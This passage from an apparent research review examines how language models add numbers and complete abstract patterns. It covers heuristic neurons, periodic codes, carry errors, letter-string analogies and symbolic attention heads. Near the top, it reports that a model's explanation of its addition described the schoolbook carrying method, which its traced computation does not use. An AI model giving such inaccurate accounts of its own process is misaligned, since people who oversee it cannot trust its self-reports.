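The "6 plus 9" unit was also active outside written sums, in a list of references where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digits being added are 9 and 6. Replacing the unit with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. Since the unit works on such different material, it encodes something more general than the answer to 36 + 59.

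When the model was asked how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The traced paths show a different method, so this description is poor evidence of how the model adds. The model probably learned to describe addition from text in which people explain their sums, but learned to add by getting better at predicting numbers.

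### Digits, words and code

If the rules work for addition in general, the same neurons should be active however a problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same problems in digits, as word problems and as Python code, found the most important neurons for each format, and kept those common to all three. Removing these shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

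A problem's format can strongly affect whether a model solves it. The smallest model solved 21 per cent of 2,520 multiplications when they were written in digits but 73 per cent when they were written in code. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in code or words but not in digits, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

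This evidence for a shared method of calculating is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and a probe can already read the answer in most cases from layer 19, so part of what they transferred may have been the finished answer. The labels also agreed only partly. For addition, 53.9 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6 per cent. So the same neurons matter for digits, words and code, but they don't always respond to the same features of the problem.

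*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) fits the idea of partial cues, though it does not isolate rules for addition. The study converted the residual stream of GPT-NeoX-20B into token predictions after each of its 44 layers. For sums with larger numbers, the predictions came close to the right size at layer 28, but the correct total became likely only around layers 35 to 40. For numbers below 100, the correct total could appear as early as layer 26. An estimate before the exact answer is compatible with both rotations and rules.

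The same model solved at most 12 per cent of problems with three numbers. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that attention often fails to bring enough of the numbers to the last position, since in 62 per cent of cases at most one number appeared there as the top prediction. This explanation is doubtful, because the model usually solves two-number problems even though only one number appeared there as the top prediction in most of them.

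Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. Accuracy fell when the quantities were close. For close pairs of metric lengths, the true difference explained only 2 per cent of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, while two crude cues explained 76 per cent: which number is larger and which unit is larger. A model that had converted both lengths to the same unit should not show this pattern. The result makes it more plausible that models use partial cues for exact tasks, but comparing lengths differs from adding.

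### Rotations and rules as descriptions of the same neurons

The best evidence for rotations is that patching a code of only nine numbers into GPT-J had 86 per cent of the effect of patching in the real activation. There would be no reason to expect this if the model used a long list of unrelated rules. The best evidence for partial rules is that they can be used to identify the neurons a particular problem needs, and that they cover all four arithmetic operations, whereas the helix describes some operations poorly.

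For addition, many of the rules could be rotations seen one neuron at a time. Suppose the residual stream already holds a helix for the total s. A neuron with the activation

max(0, cos(2π(s − 4)/5) − 0.5)

fires only if s leaves remainder 4 after division by 5, because the cosine is at most 0.31 for every other total. Changing the period to 100 and the centre to 55 gives a neuron that fires for totals from 39 to 71, 139 to 171, 239 to 271 and so on. The first neuron follows a remainder rule and the second a range rule that repeats every hundred, yet both read the same rotating code.

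*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides direct evidence for this connection. It identifies 28 neurons for addition in layer 18 of a Llama model, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that MLP layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other MLP neurons lowered it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and neurons that fire with a given period also write to waves with that period. Almost all the neurons that matter for counting months, weekdays and hours belong to the same set. The neurons have simple firing patterns, as in the bag of heuristics, and work on periodic codes, as in the rotation account.

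More of the disagreement may come from researchers looking at different stages of the computation. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Naganna and colleagues tested with digits, 1,813 of the rule labels for addition concern the total and only 491 concern the numbers being added. Earlier neurons could have already computed the sum, which the neurons that respond to the total then turn into an answer. This would match Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that GPT-J's later layers convert a helix for the total into logits.

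The two accounts still overlap only in part. Some rules, such as the one for equal numbers, are not periodic in the total. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some important units respond to totals that begin with certain digits, a pattern that a few waves also describe poorly. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

The balance may differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, the way the tokeniser splits numbers determines whether circular codes form. If a total takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one modulo 1,000, and this forces it to form circular codes. If the total is a single token, several methods work, and which one the model learns depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. For small sums in pre-trained models, the two accounts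 are best seen as overlapping descriptions of one computation. The rules describe more of what the neurons do, and the rotations explain why so many rules involve remainders.

### What each account predicts about timing

If a model adds by using many separate rules, its accuracy should rise gradually, because each new rule lets it solve a few more sums. If it instead uses a single algorithm that fails until all the parts are in place, it should suddenly become able to solve nearly all sums.

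Nikankin and colleagues looked for the rules at 13 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over this period, the model steadily gained more of the heuristic neurons it had at the end of training. At each checkpoint, those already present accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the contribution from all heuristic neurons, so the model did not replace one set of rules with another. Removing 25 relevant neurons from each layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint, so the model is unlikely to have used a separate mechanism earlier in this period.

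This supports gradual growth, but only after the ability had appeared. The researchers began at step 23,000 because it was the first checkpoint they considered that added well, so their data would not show an earlier jump.

Accuracy on different ranges of numbers also suggests that the rules cover only some cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested sums of numbers up to 99, and Nikankin and colleagues tested numbers up to 300.

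| Model | Numbers up to 99 | Numbers up to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 8B (version 3.1, then version 3) | 98.0% | 97% |

Differences between the prompts may explain some of the drop in the two weaker models. A general algorithm could also become less accurate with larger numbers if its estimate of the size is noisy. Still, the figures do not look like those of a method that works either for all numbers or for none.

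### Long numbers and carries

Long sums are a better test because there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many to cover with rules about entire numbers, so a model has to work with parts of them. Carries are the hard part because the model writes the answer from left to right and has to anticipate them.

When digits are random, the two digits in a column add up to 10 or more in 45 per cent of cases and to 8 or less in another 45 per cent. In both cases, that column alone determines whether there is a carry to the left. The carry depends on the next column to the right only when the digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in the remaining 10 per cent. A partial rule that uses one column is therefore usually right, and one that uses two or three is right more often. The table shows the share of whole sums such rules would get right if their only errors came from assuming no carry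 whenever all the columns they used added up to 9.

| Columns examined to the right | 5-digit sums | 20-digit sums | 100-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Below 0.01% | Practically 0% |
| One | 83% | 40% | 1% |
| Two | 99% | 92% | 64% |
| Three | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Extending the rules one column at a time improves them gradually, yet going from one column to two raises the score on 100-digit sums from 1 to 64 per cent. The same change adds only 16 points on 5-digit sums. A growing stock of rules can therefore produce a sharp rise in exact-match accuracy, so a sharp rise alone is not evidence of a single algorithm.

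The carrying errors that Bie and colleagues found in leading models fit a method that approximates carries better than an exact method that works for any length. Rules that cover a limited number of columns would explain the errors in columns that added up to 9. A column that adds up to 10 always produces a carry, so errors there better fit the noisy estimate that Wen and colleagues propose, unless the 10 already includes a carry from the right. This estimate serves the same purpose as the approximate total in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but is repeated for each digit.

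Falling accuracy on longer numbers is consistent with a general algorithm that sometimes makes mistakes, because even rare mistakes add up over many columns. The location of errors is more informative than their number, because random mistakes would not favour columns whose sums are close to the threshold for carrying. Researchers could test how the ability begins in a similar way, by scoring Pythia's checkpoints before step 23,000 separately on sums with no carry, one carry and a chain of carries. A model using separate rules would probably learn these groups at different times, while one using a single algorithm should learn them together.

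## How models complete abstract patterns, and whether this is abstraction

Addition always uses the same ten digits, so a model can do much of it with rules about particular numbers, but such rules do not help with a pattern made of arbitrary words. Most people who have read "ball cup ball" and "tree sock tree" would continue "lamp fish" with "lamp", although nothing about lamps or fish suggests it. Abstract reasoning, in this narrow sense, means applying a relation regardless of which items it connects.

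A model capable of abstraction should complete patterns about as well with unfamiliar items as with familiar ones. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether language models do.

### Analogies in GPT-3

The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which compared GPT-3 with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, on several kinds of analogy problem. GPT-3 received no solved examples.

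One kind was the letter-string analogy, such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" The expected answer is i j k m, because the change replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In harder versions, the solver must apply the change to something less similar, such as doubled letters (i i j j k k l l), letters in reverse order or the words "cold cool warm".

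Another kind, the digit matrix, is a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last cell missing. For example, the numbers might increase by 2 along each row, so that a row beginning 3, 5 ends in 7. Webb and colleagues modelled these problems on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that uses shapes. They wrote the problems themselves, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training.

| Test | Students | GPT-3's odds of a correct answer, relative to the students' |
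|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices, written answer | 40 | 1.88 times as high |
| Digit matrices, multiple choice | 40 | 6.27 times as high |
| Letter strings | 57 | 1.76 times as high |

If the students solved half the problems, for instance, these odds would mean that GPT-3 solved about 65, 86 and 64 per cent. The students' scores varied widely, and the best student solved every digit matrix.

GPT-3 also tended to be less accurate on the types of problem that the students found harder. Across problem types, its accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.39 on digit matrices and 0.70 on letter strings. This is only weak evidence that GPT-3 reasons as people do, because problems that combine several rules would be harder for almost any method.

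Raven's test also requires people to pick out shapes and their properties from a picture, while the digit matrices gave GPT-3 digits already sorted into cells. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but they found that people made errors at similar rates on both tests.

Another objection is that Webb and colleagues scored letter strings using their own intuitions about which answer shows abstract reasoning, as Lewis and Mitchell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Someone who takes the change from a b c d to a b c e to mean "make the last letter e" will answer i j k e, which fits the example just as well. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give a simpler case of the same ambiguity. Told that "1,2 -> 3" is valid, one learner may guess that "3,4 -> 5" is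 valid too, and another may guess "3,4 -> 3". A human score may therefore be low partly because some people correctly applied a different rule.

### Unfamiliar alphabets

Text on the internet often contains the alphabet in its usual order, so GPT-3 might produce the letter that follows l without a general concept of "next". *Response* (2023), a reply to Webb and colleagues, tested this with larger intervals between the letters and, in another version, an invented alphabet. In an alphabet that began m q b t, for example, m q b would change to m q t.

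GPT-3's accuracy fell significantly on these problems, while people's remained high. The one exception was removing a repeated letter, which doesn't require producing a new letter from the alphabet. These results are evidence against abstraction in the narrow sense, since "next in the order" is the same relation in any alphabet.

However, an invented alphabet also requires the solver to find a letter's place in an unfamiliar list and move along it, which is automatic with the ordinary alphabet. A model could recognise the relation and still fail at this step. Asking it for the next letter, without any analogy, tests this step separately. Webb, Holyoak and Lu rejected the criticism in a 2025 reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. Counterfactual tasks are altered versions of familiar ones, such as those with an invented alphabet.

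Given two solved examples, a newer model, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B (2024), solved 99.2 per cent of letter-string problems for one relation and 82.0 per cent for another. But these problems used the ordinary alphabet, so the scores do not settle the dispute.

High scores from reasoning models are also harder to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann note that writing out steps before answering improves performance on relational reasoning. A model that writes out an invented alphabet and counts along it uses a method that works for any alphabet, so its behaviour is abstract in the narrow sense. But it does part of the work in the text it writes.

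In 2022, Webb and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, so additional training already made it harder to tell where an ability came from. Earlier versions of GPT-3 did well only in some settings.

### Three kinds of attention head

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question by examining the mechanism. They used a much simpler task, in which each line of the prompt follows the pattern ABA or ABB. Psychologists have used such patterns to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn rules.

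Each prompt contained two complete lines and an unfinished third. The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and never used the same token in two lines. Llama-3.1 70B completed 95 per cent of 2,000 such prompts correctly. One example is

iac ^ ilege ^ iac

ptest ^ yi ^ ptest

ks ^ ixe ^

where the correct continuation is "ks". An ordinary induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, cannot find this answer. The current token is "^", and the tokens that followed it earlier are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe".

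Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head solve the problem in sequence. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the last item of each complete line. The second "iac" matches the first item in its line, so the head attends to that first item and copies its place in the line instead of the token itself. The residual stream at the second "iac" then contains the information "same as the first item", which the researchers call the variable A. The same happens at the second "ptest". In an ABB line, the last item would match the second item and receive the variable B.

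*Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the final "^". They attend to the last item in each of the two complete lines and copy its variable, A in both cases, to the current position. The model has now predicted that the next item will be an A, but not which token that is.

In later layers, *retrieval heads* at the same position turn the variable back into a token. They use the predicted A as a query, attend to the item that plays the role of A in the unfinished line, and copy "ks".

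The variable works like a pointer in a computer program, which holds the location of data rather than the data itself. For this to work, the model must already have marked "ks" as the A of the third line. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds this mark to the residual stream at that token, as earlier research found for other tasks.

The attention patterns mostly matched this account. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item of a line to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. This was clearer in the second line than in the first. Attention alone does not show what a head copies, so the researchers also needed causal tests.

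### Separating a token's role from its identity

In the prompt above, "ks" is both the correct token and the item in the role of A. An activation that leads the model to answer "ks" could therefore represent either the token or the role. Yang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by patching activations into this prompt from two other prompts.

One prompt reorders the same tokens to follow ABB: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". The answer is still "ks", but now because "ks" is the second item in its line. The other prompt keeps the ABA rule and the two complete lines but reverses the two tokens in the unfinished line, so the answer is "ixe".

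| Source of the patched activation | Source prompt's answer | Expected answer if the activation carries the role | Expected answer if it carries the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB prompt ending in "ixe ^ ks ^" | ks | ixe | ks |
| ABA prompt ending in "ixe ^ ks ^" | ixe | ks | ixe |

When the ABB prompt is the source, an activation that carries the role will transfer the instruction "use the second item". This will change the answer to "ixe", the second item of the unfinished line in the original prompt. An activation that carries the token will change nothing, because both prompts have the same answer. When the ABA prompt is the source, an activation that carries the token will change the answer, and one that carries the role will not.

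The researchers measured the effect by comparing two logits:

d = logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks"

score = d after patching − d before patching

A positive score means the patch moved the model towards "ixe". They repeated the tests with ABB as the original rule and averaged the results. To rule out chance effects, they shuffled the values from before and after patching 5,000 times and kept only heads with scores so high that chance would produce even one such head anywhere in the model less than 5 per cent of the time.

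The role had an effect in early layers at the last items of the complete lines, and in middle layers at the final "^". The token had an effect in later layers, also at the final "^". The three-stage account predicts these positions and this order, and only a small share of the heads were involved. The two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone, because a component that merely disrupted the original answer would score in both. However, a patch can score positively without changing the model's answer, because it can raise the logit of "ixe" and still leave "ks" ahead.

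### Removing the heads and reading their outputs

Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads on 40 new prompts, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed randomly chosen heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's more than 5,000 heads to lower the probability as much.

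The model therefore needs all three kinds of head. Yang and colleagues also call the heads sufficient, because patching them changes the model's responses predictably. But this does not show that the heads could produce the behaviour on their own, which is the usual standard for a circuit.

The researchers compared the heads' outputs for pairs of prompts to find out what the outputs contain. If a head's output carries only roles, two prompts with the same role should give similar outputs even when the tokens differ, whereas if it carries only tokens, the outputs should be similar when the tokens match, even if the roles differ. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and those each possibility predicts.

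| Head | Fit if outputs carry roles | Fit if outputs carry tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs fit the account, although the symbol abstraction heads' outputs retain some information about the specific tokens. The inputs to these heads fit less well. If the heads find matches by comparing tokens, their queries and keys should mainly carry token identity. The queries matched the token pattern slightly better than the role pattern (0.41 against 0.30), but the keys matched the role pattern much better (0.62 against 0.22).

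In another test, the researchers trained a probe to tell ABA from ABB using prompts with one set of tokens and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was right more than 98 per cent of the time for both symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads. So at least part of each head's output represents the rule independently of the tokens.

The symbolic induction heads are largely different from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads in the model, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.11 with the score for copying repeated text. It had a correlation of 0.86 with a measure of how much a head contributes to *function vectors*, which are activations that represent the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. The middle stage is therefore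 mainly a new explanation of what a known group of heads does. Symbol abstraction heads also contribute to function vectors, but at the last items of the complete lines (correlation 0.47).

### Other models and other patterns

The researchers repeated the patching tests in 12 more models. With ten examples in the prompt, all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models completed the patterns almost perfectly, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models performed poorly. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

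Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may emerge only above a certain model size or amount of training data. In their comparison, the amount of data seems the more likely explanation, because the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 model has 2 billion, but Gemma-2 is five years newer and had far more training text. The number of layers is also an unlikely explanation. GPT-2's smallest version has 12 layers, and in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) trained small models on sequences that followed abstract templates and found that two layers were enough to learn a template.

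The GPT-2 results also raise a difficulty for the three-stage account. These models had almost no symbol abstraction heads, yet they did have heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval. If symbolic induction heads work on variables that symbol abstraction heads supply, it is unclear what they work on in GPT-2. Perhaps GPT-2 computes a weaker version of the variable in many heads, each with an effect too small to detect, or perhaps the test at the final position also picks up heads that do something simpler.

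The same three stages appeared in Llama-3.1 70B for two harder tasks. One was a letter-string analogy, in which the model had to replace either the last letter with the next one in the alphabet or the first letter with the previous one. The other used word pairs:

| Relation | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | impoverished : poor | courageous : brave | lazy : | idle |
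| Antonym | rich : poor | fearful : brave | energetic : | idle |

As with ABA and ABB, the two prompts have the same answer but different relations, so patching between them can separate the relation from the word.

The final stage must work differently here, because "idle" does not appear in the prompt and a head cannot copy it. The model has to obtain the word from what it learned in training about "lazy" or "energetic". Heads that were important for ABA and ABB were often important for letter strings too, but the scores for word pairs had low or even negative correlations with those for the other tasks, and with each other. Llama-3.1 70B therefore seems to go through similar stages for all three tasks without using one general mechanism.

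### A variable or a position

The most obvious limitation is that the ABA task is simple. The answer is always either the first or the second item in the unfinished line, so a model that copied one of them at random would be right half the time. A score of 95 per cent is well above that, but the model has to make only one binary choice.

The task is also too simple to show whether a model is using variables or positions. A is always the first item and B is always the second, so "the next item is an A" and "copy the first item" lead to the same answer in every prompt and the same result in every patching test. Even the choice between the ABA and ABB rules could rest on a simpler cue than a variable, since neighbouring items match only in ABB. A detector for repeated neighbours would work for any tokens, so the probe's high accuracy on new tokens does not rule it out.

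Yang and colleagues tested how symbolic induction heads find the right item in the earlier lines, using four-item lines that followed the rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The heads' queries and keys matched the item's position within its line (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) better than they matched the variable just before it (0.33 and 0.29), which a direct counterpart of an ordinary induction head would use to find the item.

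So these heads seem mainly to transfer what filled the same slot in earlier lines. This is still abstract in the narrow sense, because it works for any tokens, but it is less flexible than a rule about variables and probably fails more often when the examples differ in length.

These objections concern how much the heads can do, but they don't undermine the finding that part of the model's computation represents a role separately from the token that fills it. When the tokens are arbitrary, this finding is good evidence that the model does more than recall sequences similar to those in its training text.

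### Roles and fillers in a vector

Separate evidence comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which investigates how a vector can record which item is in which role. Adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total for "cats chase dogs" as for "dogs chase cats", so the sum doesn't record who chases whom.

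Their proposed solution, the tensor product representation, dates from 1990. It gives each item, or *filler*, a vector f and each role a vector r, multiplies every number in f by every number in r, and adds up the results for all the pairs:

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here ⊗ stands for the multiplication, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, the letter A is the number 1 and C is 3, while the role "first" is [1, 0] and the role "second" is [0, 1]. Then

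CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

AC = 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3]

and the order is preserved. After W and b have transformed the space, the numbers no longer mean anything to a human reader, but the arrangement remains and a network can still use it.

McCoy and colleagues fitted such equations to the activations of seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2-XL. When they replaced a model's activations with the equation's output, the model behaved largely as before. They could also edit a single role in a representation. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

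An equation with many adjustable numbers can match the data it was fitted to and still fail on new data, so McCoy and colleagues left out certain combinations of words and roles when fitting the equation. For example, they fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still described sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. The models therefore combine words and roles systematically rather than storing each pair separately.

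This evidence is about what the activations contain, while Yang and colleagues describe steps that produce an answer. GPT-2-XL's activations fit the role-and-filler equation, yet the model does poorly on ABA and ABB even after ten examples. A model can therefore represent items in roles without being able to infer from examples which role comes next.

### What the word "symbolic" adds

The debate about symbols is older than language models. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". They rejected the neural networks of the time as models of the mind because those networks, unlike systems that manipulate symbols, did not have this property by design.

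Yang and colleagues think their results partly support both sides. Llama-3.1 70B learned to complete abstract patterns without built-in symbol processing, which counts against the claim that a network needs it from the start. But the model apparently did so by developing something like symbols of its own, which supports the claim that abstract thought requires them. The transformer architecture may have made this easier, since it already compares positions by their keys and copies their values, which are separate from the keys.

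Griffiths and colleagues draw another conclusion from the same kind of progress. If networks can combine ideas and learn quickly without an explicit symbolic system, then people's ability to do so is no longer strong evidence that human minds are symbolic. In David Marr's terms, they regard symbols as a description of the problem that a mind or a model has to solve, and networks as a better description of the procedure that solves it. Taylor Webb is an author of both papers, so the two positions are presumably compatible. Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to fall between a faithful implementation of a symbolic system and something with no symbols at all.

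Whether the heads in Llama-3.1 70B count as symbolic depends on the standard. In a strict symbolic system, a rule works the same way whatever its variables contain. Part of the symbol abstraction heads' output meets this standard or nearly does, but the full output does not because it contains traces of the tokens, so "symbol-like" is a safer description. These traces might explain why language models reason worse when a logical argument conflicts with what they know about the world, but Yang and colleagues have not tested this.

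People do not meet the strict standard either. They too judge an argument's validity partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Griffiths and colleagues report that some networks match the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models do. The larger difference between people and models may be in how much data they need to learn language. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people need 10 to 100 million words, while large language models need trillions and are much less impressive when trained on human amounts.

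Much of that text already has a symbolic structure, because people wrote it using grammar, logic, mathematics and computer code. Griffiths and colleagues take this as a sign that symbolic systems remain essential for describing what networks learn. The heads show only that a general-purpose network can acquire symbol-like variables from text with symbolic structure, not that such variables would emerge from data without it.

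## The conceptual-threshold hypothesis: its premises and its versions

GPT-2's failures on ABA and ABB patterns and its near-total lack of symbol abstraction heads suggest that, in general, a model gains an ability only once it has all the parts that ability requires.

The idea has no standard name or statement. Researchers have proposed it in remarks about composite tasks, in comparisons with freezing and melting, and in a few mathematical models with different definitions of a part. This report uses *conceptual-threshold hypothesis* as a label for all these versions.

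### Four premises

The versions share four premises:

1. An ability depends on a definite set of internal concepts or parts, such as a code for numbers, a head that moves information, or a variable that marks a role.
2. Larger models and longer training add such parts.
3. Performance stays near the floor until the set is sufficient.
4. Completing the set causes performance to rise.

The floor is the score expected from guessing, which is about zero for written sums and one half for a choice between two tokens.

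The second premise is the least controversial, since researchers have observed induction heads and the circuit for modular addition forming during training. The third premise makes the hypothesis more than a truism. If a model adds by using many partial rules and improves with each one, the third premise is false even though the first two are true.

The fourth premise is a causal claim, so showing that a part and an ability appear together is not enough to support it. The best causal evidence so far is Olsson and colleagues' experiment with mixed keys, in which giving one-layer models the part they lacked produced the ability.

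The hypothesis can also become circular. If a model has a number code and can carry but still cannot add, a defender can always reply that some other part is missing. To test the hypothesis, researchers therefore have to list the parts and decide how to detect them before they measure the ability.

### Capacity: a minimum number of gates

In the simplest version, a small model lacks an ability because it has no room for the complete procedure. *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, a May 2025 post on John D. Cook's blog, illustrates this with a circuit that adds 1 to a byte. The author (probably Wayne Joubert, who replies to comments under the post) offers the argument as a plausible mechanism, not a proof.

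A byte is a row of eight bits, so it can represent the numbers from 0 to 255. To add 1, a circuit flips the last bit, and flips any other bit if all the bits to its right are 1. For example, 87 is 01010111, and flipping the last four bits gives 01011000, which is 88. (After 255, the count starts again at 0.) The standard circuit does this with 14 logic gates, if a gate that tests whether two bits differ counts as one. A better circuit may need fewer, but no circuit with fewer than some minimum number of gates, K, can increment every byte.

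By analogy, a language model's parameters can store only a limited number of bits, which the model has to divide among all the tasks in its training text. As models grow, the share for one task eventually becomes large enough to hold a fully accurate procedure, and the ability seems to appear suddenly.

The example is less abrupt than it sounds, because a circuit that increments only the last few bits and copies the others is right whenever no carry reaches the copied bits.

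| Gates | Bits the circuit handles | Bytes it increments correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 5 | 96.9% |
| 12 | 7 | 99.2% |
| 14 | 8 | 100% |

When a test is scored in the ordinary way, by the share of questions answered correctly, the ability grows from the first gate. The jump at K appears only if the circuit must get every byte right. The post acknowledges that the all-or-nothing result depends on this requirement. It also mentions the evidence that language models add with a bag of heuristics, in which case correct answers would accumulate more gradually.

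For arithmetic, this version predicts that exact addition of numbers of a given length requires a minimum model size, below which no amount of data or training is enough. If this minimum exists, it is very small. Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-small learned to add numbers up to 260 perfectly, and it is about a hundred times smaller than the GPT-3 model at which arithmetic scores first rose noticeably.

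However, GPT-2-small could use all its parameters for addition, while GPT-3 also had to learn everything else in its training text. The capacity version is therefore more plausible as a claim about the share of a model's parameters that goes to addition. That share depends on the training data as well as the model's size, so adding more sums to the training text should lower the size at which addition appears.

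Depth is the clearest capacity limit for abstract rules. But an induction head needs only two layers, so depth does not explain why much deeper models lack the ability.

The capacity version would be wrong about an ability if a model below the supposed minimum size acquired it through longer training or better data alone. Du and colleagues' results suggest that it is wrong about the ability to answer examination questions, because models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

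### Conjunction: every part at once

A second version concerns the number of abilities a task requires rather than the model's capacity for them. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues describe it as the argument, shared by several earlier papers, that composition has a "multiplicative" effect on performance. In this account, a model cannot do well on a composite task until it has the abilities for all the individual steps, and then its performance suddenly improves.

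If an ability needs k parts, and a model has each with probability q independently of the others, then

probability of having all the parts = q^k

If a model has each of ten parts with probability q, its chance of having all ten is 0.1 per cent at q = 0.5, 11 per cent at q = 0.8 and 60 per cent at q = 0.95. Most of the rise therefore comes late, even if q increases steadily.

This has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' scoring formula p^n for an answer of n tokens, but the two formulas describe different situations. Suppose researchers train 1,000 models from different seeds. If q is 0.8 and the ability needs ten parts, about 107 of the models have all ten and can do the task, while the rest stay at the floor. If instead every model gets each of ten tokens right 80 per cent of the time, all 1,000 models score about 11 per cent. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers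 need the individual models' scores to tell the two explanations apart.

Single-token answers offer another test. When n is 1, exact-match accuracy equals p, so the scoring formula cannot turn a gradual rise into a steep one. The conjunction version still predicts a steep rise, because the number of internal parts does not change. A model that writes three-digit totals as one token, as Llama-3 does, and has enough saved checkpoints would suit this test.

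Both tests treat a part as either present or absent. If parts can be half-formed and work only some of the time, q becomes a measure of their reliability, and every model's score will again rise gradually. The assumption that parts are independent is also doubtful, because some parts cannot work without others. If ten parts always appear in the same order, the chance of having all ten equals the chance of having the tenth.

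For arithmetic, the parts might be a way of representing numbers, attention heads that bring both numbers to the last position, layers that compute the total, and a way of handling carries. The conjunction version predicts that a model missing one of these parts will fail on every sum that requires it, and that supplying the missing part will produce the ability at once. Models should therefore be able to solve sums without carries before they can solve sums of the same length with carries.

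The results for GPT-2-small fit the prediction only partly. With pre-trained number vectors, the model added perfectly, as would be expected if they were the missing part. But it solved more than half the sums even when trained from scratch, so the vectors helped a great deal but were not necessary.

Abstract rules are a better case for the conjunction version, since Llama-3.1 70B needs all three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues found. A model with only two kinds should do no better than guessing between the two items in the unfinished line, and its accuracy should jump when the third kind forms. The GPT-2 models are consistent with the first prediction. The second concerns what happens during training, so it can't be tested on finished models.

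A rise in performance while one of the listed parts was still absent would count against this version, because that part would then not be necessary. So would performance that stayed at the floor long after separate tests had found every part, since the parts would then not be sufficient.

### Connection: how separate facts link up

In the third version, a model learns many separate facts, which begin to support one another once enough of them link up. This version involves no particular missing part. Lubana and colleagues base it on percolation, the study in physics and mathematics of when random links join scattered points into one large cluster.

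Suppose a model's training data includes the statements that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks, but not that a lawyer is stoic. These statements still link "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walks" and "man". If the model treats linked items as members of the same class, it can classify "a lawyer is stoic" as a valid combination. "Telephone" and "rings" have no link to any of these words, so the model has no basis for classifying "a telephone walks" as valid.

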